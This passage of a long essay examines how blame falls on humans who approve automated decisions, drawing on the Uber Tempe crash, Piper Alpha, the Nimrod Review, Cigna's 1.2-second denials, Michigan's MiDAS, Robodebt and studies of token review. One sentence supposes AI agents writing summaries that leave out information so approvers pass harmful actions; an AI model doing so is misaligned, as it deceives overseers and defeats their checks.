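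Lack of control is easier to show at Three Mile Island, where the operators acted on false information, than on Flight 447, where the pilots could still have saved the plane. Elish accepts that the correction was simple. The pilots struggled partly because they were underprepared, since two of the three had spent most of their flying hours watching automation do the work. The evidence about blame is thinner. It is mostly a few headlines and news reports, which show that some journalists focused on the operators but not how many readers agreed.

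Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, which happened when technicians quickly entered an incorrect series of commands. The *New York Times* blamed the computer. Elish points out that when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of a malfunction except patients' complaints of pain. If these facts explain why the technicians weren't blamed, a manager who approves agents' actions is most likely to be blamed when a loss becomes public quickly and the approval screen had shown at least a hint of the problem.

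### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Vasquez was "on the loop", like a manager who watches a list of payments and can stop any of them.

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.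 The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. It warned Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

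Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to glance away from the road to use a tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a lapse. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without a background in safety.

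Vasquez had some control over what happened. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking at work messages on one phone while the show played on another.

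The NTSB also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about charges to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving one person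 in the car. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation and presented the case as a likely moral crumple zone. The final report complicates that view, because Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she couldn't put a second person in the car, turn the Volvo's automatic braking back on or remove the one-second delay. Uber made all three changes before it resumed testing, and also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Only Vasquez was criminally punished, although Uber had more ways to prevent the crash.

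### The permits on Piper Alpha

Paperwork played a larger part in the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on this North Sea oil platform and 167 men died. The platform used permits to work, which are signed forms for authorising a job on dangerous equipment and notifying everyone else that the equipment is out of use.

That day, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), workers had isolated one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid, and removed its safety valve for recertification. They covered the open pipe with a metal plate. The pump was also due for an overhaul that hadn't started, and each job had its own permit. According to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a safety bulletin for chemical engineers, the crews discussed the pump at the change of shift but not the missing valve, and the logs didn't mention it either. The night shift started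 the pump, and gas leaked from it and ignited.

CCPS adds that staff followed the permit procedure inconsistently and left out important information, including signatures. But the night shift could not have learned about the valve even from a complete, properly signed permit for the overhaul. The same danger exists if one manager approves an agent's request to change a supplier's bank details and another approves the payment, because both signatures may be accurate without either manager knowing enough to stop a fraud.

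Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had expected it to be about hardware. He came to see the management of safety as fundamental, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen criticized Occidental, which ran the platform, for not training staff enough to make the permit system effective. The managers had also taken the absence of complaints about permits as a sign that all was well.

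The people who filled in the permits each controlled one job for one shift, while Occidental controlled the training and the handover procedure and received most of the inquiry's criticism. Piper Alpha is therefore a poor example of a moral crumple zone, at least in Cullen's account. An investigator who had looked no further than the last worker to handle the form could easily have created one.

### The people the Nimrod Review named

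People approved safety documents for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft without properly reading them. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, a set of documents meant to identify the aircraft's dangers and show that they were under control, had missed the key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the technology firm QinetiQ as independent adviser.

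The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (usually called the Nimrod Review), found that the ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision and had signed off BAE Systems' reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ should have been a further check, but its task manager, Martyn Mahy, had either signed off the reports without reading them or approved their sign-off, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

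The review singled out ten people. *Nimrod report individuals named* (2009) lists five at the ministry, three at BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ. They included Mahy, BAE Systems manager Eric Prince, and General Sir Sam Cowan, the ministry's first Chief of Defence Logistics. Haddon-Cave wrote that Prince had been prepared to let the customer get a deliberately misleading impression of how complete the work was. At least one signatory's career had suffered no lasting damage by then. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, notes that the wing commander who signed off the safety case had since risen to air commodore.

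These signatories had far more control than the three finance managers. They could have read the set of reports they had to approve, or refused to sign, whereas the managers faced 2,000 requests a day. BAE Systems' misleading presentation is some excuse, but mainly for people who had read what it sent them. The criticism the signatories received seems roughly proportionate to what they could have done.

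Haddon-Cave also examined decisions made above the people who signed. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the review, describes how reorganisation and savings targets had pushed safety "off the top of the agenda" at the ministry. In a speech 25 years after Piper Alpha, published as UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave added that the aircraft were ageing and heavily used, and that years of fuel leaks had come to seem normal. The review criticised a general as well as the people who signed, so the blame did not fall on the signatories alone.

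Different procedures may partly explain the difference from Tempe. Cullen and Haddon-Cave had to find out why a whole system had failed, and could follow the causes upwards. Once Polk had ruled out charges against Uber, the court in Arizona only had to consider Vasquez. A finance director who investigates a loss by looking up who approved the payment has chosen the narrower kind of inquiry, perhaps without noticing.

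### Whom people blame in experiments

Prosecutors, journalists and judges have their own reasons for choosing whom to blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked ordinary people to read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. In some versions a human drove and a machine could intervene, and in others the roles were reversed. Participants rated how much the human and the machine were each to blame and how much each had caused the death.

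When only one driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the other would have missed, people blamed a machine about as much as a human. The average ratings were 50 for the machine and 53 for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, people blamed the machine less than the human. The table shows the second study's ratings for these cases. The ratings for the machine include its manufacturer, and those for the humans are calculated from the regression that Awad and colleagues report.

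| Main driver | Backup driver | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | Not comparable | 76 |
| Machine | Human | 70 | 60 |
| Human | Machine | 73 | 49 |

Adding a human backup who also failed cut the machine's rating by about 16 points. Sharing the blame between two drivers doesn't fully explain the drop, because in the first study a machine that was driving got 68 with a machine as backup and 57 with a human. Low expectations of machines don't explain the difference either, because people thought the machine and the human equally competent. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

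The experiment measures the protection described in Elish's definition, because people blamed the same machine less for the same error when a person had also failed to prevent the death. It doesn't show that people blame the innocent, since the humans in these stories had made a real mistake.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found what looks like the reverse. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles, then choose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate. Some could delegate to another person and others to an algorithm. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. The participants whose pay was at stake could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's earnings or take up to €4 away, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and on the result.

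Delegating made no significant difference to the reward after a success, but after a failure, people who had delegated to a machine fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person. Participants don't seem to have foreseen this, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to a machine than to a person. Someone can therefore benefit from having a machine to blame without having chosen it for that reason.

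So involving a human reduced the blame on the machine in one experiment, while involving a machine reduced the blame on the human in the other. The humans had different roles. In the study by Awad and colleagues, the human was in the car and missed a chance to prevent the death. In the study by Feier and colleagues, the human handed over the task and then could not correct a mistake. The experiments also differed in other ways, since one group read about a death and the other could lose a few euros, but the humans' roles alone could account for the results.

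In a company that uses AI agents, the finance director who decided to use them is in the position of the delegator, and the manager who approves a fraudulent payment is in the position of the backup driver. If both results carry over, the director would get less blame than for delegating the work to people, and the manager would shield the agent and its maker from blame. Neither experiment included both roles in the same story. But Feier and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shifted blame by delegating even to someone who was effectively powerless. A director who appoints an overloaded manager to approve the agents' work might shift blame in the same way.

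### The liability sponge

Elish also describes operators as "liability sponges", people whose presence absorbs liability for negligence that might otherwise fall on a company or the maker of a system. To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused foreseeable harm as a result. A judge or jury can easily understand that a driver should watch the road, but to show that a manufacturer designed its software carelessly, the claimant may need expert witnesses and access to the code. The person with the last chance to prevent the harm is therefore often the easiest defendant to make a case against.

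The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that AI strains this part of the law because users often can't foresee a system's particular mistakes and may be unable to catch them. If a court accepts this excuse, the victim may have nobody to sue, but rejecting it may mean demanding more care than anyone could give.

A sign-off can make a user look more responsible in law whether or not it adds a useful check. In 2015, Tesla proposed requiring drivers to "sign off" on an automatic lane change by using the turn signal. Elish gives this as an example of a human who is both superfluous and essential. The sign-off may prevent a crash if the driver looks first, but even a driver who doesn't look will find it harder to claim afterwards that the car decided to change lanes.

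An employee who takes the legal blame usually doesn't have to pay the damages. In English and American law, an employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so a supplier harmed by a careless approval can sue the company. (Company officers can face separate penalties.) In such a case, blaming the manager protects the agent's developer more than the manager's employer, which still has to pay. Criminal punishment is different because an employer can't serve an employee's sentence. After an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber settled with her family, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was sentenced to probation.

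Comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents can help show whether a company keeps approvers mainly as liability sponges. If the three finance managers' time costs £60 an hour, their 18 hours of review cost £1,080 a day. If they catch 5% of harmful actions, as the tired testers did, they stop 0.6 a day. If each would have cost £200, the review prevents £120 of losses a day. A company that knows this and keeps paying for review must have a reason other than reducing losses. It may be complying with a law that requires human oversight, as the EU AI Act does for some systems, or it may want a named person to hold responsible.

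### When the person who signs is a manager

Unlike Elish's operators, a manager may have chosen the automation and decided how many people would supervise it. Suppose one of the three finance managers joined last month and inherited 2,000 approvals a day. Another proposed the agents, recommended cutting the number of approvers to three, and earns a bonus from the savings. Their signatures look the same in the log, and each had ten seconds to spot a fraudulent payment.

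Devitt (2022), who writes about AI in the armed forces, excuses people's ignorance unless they caused it themselves. That would excuse the new manager, who could refuse a payment but knew almost nothing about it, for reasons somebody else had created. The manager who proposed the arrangement was just as ignorant about the payment, but had helped to cause that ignorance, and is to blame for that rather than for careless clicking.

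Someone who profits from a risk has less reason to complain about bearing the losses, so it may be fair to take back a manager's bonus after a large loss. But profit doesn't prove fault, since a shareholder may gain much more from the agents than any manager does without knowing the agents exist.

A moral crumple zone can also protect senior managers. They often decide who has to sign, and may give the job to someone with less power to object. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples", as distinct from bad ones, because they are good people whose institutions put them where they can't decide well. Devitt expects society to punish them while those who created and deployed the system face little accountability. A newly promoted manager who has to approve agents' work as a condition of the job fits this description better than the director who designed the job.

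Whether a manager is a moral crumple zone depends less on rank than on what the manager could have changed before the loss. The new manager could have done little except warn the director, while the manager who proposed the agents could have asked for more staff, fewer agents or a better screen. A fair inquiry would examine those choices as well as the approval itself.

### Operators who were at fault

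The term "moral crumple zone" can apply to people who deserve some blame but receive far more than their share. Elish's definition requires limited control, not innocence, and Elish says that operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse. Critics can object that the idea excuses careless people, but Vasquez can fit the definition without having been a helpless bystander. The term doesn't apply where the blame matches the fault, as it roughly did for the people who signed off the Nimrod reports, who could have read them.

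A person's share of the blame is difficult to judge, but it helps to ask how other people would have done in the same job. The NTSB concluded that humans are consistently poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber's infrequent checks had already caught 18 operators using phones. If most people in a job would eventually miss the same danger, the failure is due more to the job than to the person. This only partly excuses Vasquez because, although drifting attention is hard to prevent, a television show is easy to switch off. It is a better excuse for a finance manager who has ten seconds for each request and reads it as well as that time allows.

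Others would defend holding the nearest person answerable because it makes people more careful. Devitt quotes Nissenbaum's view that accountability can be "a powerful tool for motivating better practices". Cymek's research offers some experimental support, since people who shared a monitoring task relaxed less when they expected someone to track their individual performance. A manager who knows that the director will ask about an approved fraud has a reason to check new bank accounts more carefully.

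But once the three managers are using their 18 hours well, blaming them more can't make them check more. They might protect themselves by refusing hundreds of harmless actions, or by concealing how little they read. The threat of blame would do more good if it applied to the director, who can hire approvers or reduce the number of agents. A company can ask the managers to explain how they used their time, and the director to explain why the managers had so little of it.

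One can also exaggerate how much a moral crumple zone protects a company. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, and Uber had rebuilt much of its safety organisation before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Pressure from the governor, investigators and the public may have given Uber enough reason to change without a criminal case. A company that loses £40,000 to a fraudster faces no such pressure. If it dismisses the manager but keeps the same workload, the next manager will also have only ten seconds to review each action.

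## Token human review in automated decisions

Token review, or rubber-stamping, is human review that is recorded but doesn't affect the outcome. In the invented company, the three managers' reviews would be token if the same payments would have gone out without them. Insurers, benefit agencies and other large organisations had people sign off on automated decisions long before AI agents existed. Journalists, courts and auditors have since found out how much some of those people contributed to the decisions.

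### Signs of token review

Token review is easiest to spot when a decision took less time than reading the file would have, such as two seconds for ten pages. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked properly, since the inspectors who checked circuit boards after a robot had done so took their time and still missed defects.

Another sign is that reviewers almost never reverse a decision, although the system makes many mistakes. A low reversal rate means little without that second fact. Suppose a share p of the system's decisions are wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of those, and also reverses a share f of the correct ones by mistake. The reversal rate is then

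p·c + (1 − p)·f.

Very different reviewers can have the same rate. Each of these three reverses 100 of 10,000 decisions, or 1%.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions by the system | Catch rate | Correct decisions reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Misses nearly everything | 2,000 | 5% | 0 | 1,900 |
| Reverses decisions at random | 2,000 | 1% | 80 | 2,060 |

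The random reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than the system made alone. An organisation that knows only the reversal rate can't tell which of the three reviewers it employs. It also needs an estimate of p, which it can get by having experts decide a random sample of cases from scratch. A high reversal rate doesn't show that the review is effective, because a reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse about half of all decisions.

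The most direct way to test whether human review is token is to compare outcomes with and without the reviewer. An agency could randomly assign half its cases to reviewers, let the system decide the other half, and have experts judge both sets of decisions. This takes planning, and most of the evidence on token review comes instead from how long reviews took and from people who reopened old files.

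### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In many American states, a health insurer's own doctors must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, a nurse typically screened the claim and passed it to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to review claims. Former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it cost less to pay for cheap tests than to deny them.

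Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial, and a medical director signs the denials in batches. ProPublica, which investigated the system in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors signed without opening patients' files.

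Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 per working day, which is more than each manager at the invented company has to approve. Two colleagues denied over 80,000 and 63,000. If all these figures cover the same two months, these three people signed more than four-fifths of the denials.

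The savings depended on the review being this quick. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, reviewing these claims the ordinary way would have cost more than rejecting them saved. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would have required hiring many more medical directors.

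Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that a physician had ordered to check Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled both Cigna doctors seven months after the test.

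Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose a fifth of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients with a good case appealed no more often than anyone else. Then 60,000 denials would be wrong, but patients would appeal only 3,000 of them. Even if all those appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse only 1% of its denials, and the system would look very accurate in its records.

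Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reproduces a statement in which the company said that the review takes place only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Muney argued in defence that the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. That may be true of many of them, but it is a defence only of the list, and if the list is sound, the doctor's click adds nothing to it. Two former Cigna doctors also said that the claims arrived without basic information such as the patient's gender, so a doctor who stopped to consider a claim would have had little information to judge it by.

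When patients sued in 2023, Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. The judge rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that nobody could reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. However, a court ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

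Three of the six patients couldn't pursue the complaint about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their claims, and they had no evidence to rebut it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that other insurers have used the same defence and that patients find it hard to disprove. Patients can't see what a doctor did before signing a letter, only the doctor's name on it.

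By August 2026, two patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut, and a similar case against UnitedHealth was still running in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026).

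### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a rare comparison between decisions that a computer made alone and decisions that a person also handled. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. An early review of some of the computer's findings found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then rechecked every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

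| How the agency reached the finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings (MIRS News Service, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, 2017). The accusations of fraud in these cases were wrong, though most of the people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, without meaning to cheat.

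These figures don't show whether investigators cut the error rate in half, did better than that, or made no difference. The two groups of cases weren't alike to begin with, because the second group also involved contact with the person accused, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). The 22,589 cases also include only those that ended in a penalty, so they leave out anyone an investigator cleared.

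Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong when they reached the investigators, the same share as in the other group. If the investigators confirmed all 15 correct accusations and the agency later found 44% of the confirmed cases to be wrong, the investigators must have confirmed about 12 wrong accusations and thrown out the other 73, a catch rate of 86%. But the published figures would also fit if the investigators cleared nobody and had simply received stronger cases, which would make their catch rate zero.

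Halfway through its recheck of the cases that staff had handled, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had rechecked. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. If the cases with averaged wages had been sound, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

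An investigator who carefully followed the agency's method would have made the same averaging mistake. More time per case would have helped only if the investigator had used it to ask the employer for weekly figures or to question the method. Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done the first time. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan. That change stops a computer from making findings alone, but it couldn't by itself have prevented the averaging mistake.

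### Who approved Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, from 2015 to 2019, it compared the fortnightly earnings reported by people on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Now the government wrote to the people concerned and told them to explain the discrepancies. If they didn't, it divided their annual income evenly across the year and sent them a bill. More than 400,000 people received unlawful debts.

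Robodebt removed most human review of individual cases, so the approvals that mattered were those of the scheme itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced them in its 2023 report. In late 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way didn't comply with the law. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan might need new legislation, and he agreed to develop the plan further. Weeks later, the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and didn't explain the averaging.

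The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask the obvious question of why the legal position had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because the minister wanted the proposal. Morrison rejected the findings about his own conduct.

Unlike Cigna's doctors, the Cabinet ministers had enough time, but the document they were given omitted the fact they most needed. The scheme couldn't have started without their approval, yet that approval did very little to check whether the scheme was legal.

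Later proceedings against the people involved have been slow. The Royal Commission referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. Its reason was that an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, announced that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total.

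The anti-corruption commission later reversed its decision and investigated. In March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, summarises the findings in her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme.

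Both findings concern deceiving somebody whose job was to check. A company's approvers can be deceived in the same way if the people who design their screens, or the agents that write the summaries, leave out information that would lead them to reject an action.

The commission cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that Morrison was one of them. This doesn't contradict the Royal Commission, because whether somebody was corrupt is a narrower question than whether they approved a scheme without asking enough about it. Another member of parliament, Andrew Wilkie (2026), called the outcome "a rare moment of accountability" but said many people would find it hard to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm.

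A smaller case suggests that the government had not fully solved the problem. In 2025, the Ombudsman found that two agencies had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider whether cancelling was appropriate in each case, but the automated process kept cancelling payments without even a token human review.

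### Uber's drivers and Israel's targets

Uber's software flags drivers for suspected fraud, and the company can then close their accounts, which ends their work for Uber. Drivers in Britain and Portugal challenged several of these decisions in the Netherlands, where Uber has its international headquarters. European data protection law restricts such decisions if no human takes a real part in them. Uber replied that specialist staff had investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

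A court in Amsterdam accepted this description in 2021, but the appeal court did not in April 2023. Both courts considered the same two-signature procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the signatories had contributed. They held that Uber, which had all the records, hadn't shown that its staff had any real influence on most of the disputed decisions, and described the staff's part as not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

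In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had allegedly used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets for air strikes. An operator said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Fast Company's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* recounts that the check had shrunk to confirming that the target was male. +972's sources put the system's error rate at about 10%, and this check could correct only the errors in which the target was a woman. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that such systems are only tools for analysts, who have to examine each target independently. +972's report relies on anonymous sources, and no outside body has been able to examine the army's records.

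### Policies that rely on human oversight

These cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common token review is. Ben Green looked at the rules instead, examining 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid computers from making decisions alone. Others stress that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

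Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They tend to defer to the software, partly because of automation bias, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The policies can therefore do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official can take the blame if the algorithm fails.

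Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works, with evidence from tests. The public or its representatives should then be able to reject the plan. Mitchell and colleagues extend the point to AI agents. Official guidance lists what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret outputs and intervene, but includes little about whether they can realistically do these things for each decision.

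Green's conclusion depends on how well laboratory findings apply to officials at work, since the review didn't measure what happened under the 41 policies. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, comes closer to real conditions. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, from Italy and Germany, chose between job applicants or loan applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some used a system that discriminated, while others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

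The professionals followed the discriminatory system's advice as often as the fair one's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect. The quality of the decisions therefore depended far more on the system than on their oversight. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

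Discrimination may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch. A recommendation to hire one man instead of one woman can look reasonable, and the bias appears only across hundreds of decisions. A finance manager has the same difficulty with an agent that pays one supplier slightly too much every week. The manager will probably never find the pattern while approving payments one by one, but could find it by analysing them together.

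Adding a reviewer can also make people more willing to use a system. In an online experiment with 292 people, which Sele and Chugunova published in 2024, participants were more likely to choose an algorithm's predictions if they could adjust them, but they were least likely to step in when the predictions were least accurate. Review made people more likely to use the algorithm without improving the results, much as Green feared.

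### When reviewers do correct errors

Some reviewers do much better than this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse decide which reports to investigate with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the records in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it.

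A later study of the same county (Cheng et al., 2022) found that the workers also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was nine percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

The Allegheny workers had information that the score did not reflect. They had spoken to the caller, who might have described a child's injuries or sounded like an angry neighbour, and they could look up the family's records. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed. Cigna's doctors did not see the full patient file, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not call anyone for more information.

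*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the system at the task, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. One possible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. The results are discouraging for companies whose agents are becoming better than their managers at the work the managers review, except where a manager can find out something the agent can't.

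Some of the clearest examples of real review come from Cigna itself. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, read files that nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how she found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one file, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient when it was her newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial.

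Day said her bosses didn't want to hear about the mistakes. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on their decisions, so a doctor who stopped to correct a file looked slow. She said her bosses warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job unless she worked faster. If the invented company ranked its three managers by requests answered per hour, the one who phoned suppliers about new bank accounts would come last.

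## Personal accountability for company signatures

Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but the patients sued Cigna. This usually happens when employees sign for a company and their signatures turn out to be worthless. Lawmakers have tried to change this by making particular people personally accountable for what they sign. They hope that people whose reputations and careers are at stake will take more care and make the rest of the organisation do the same.

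### Robo-signing

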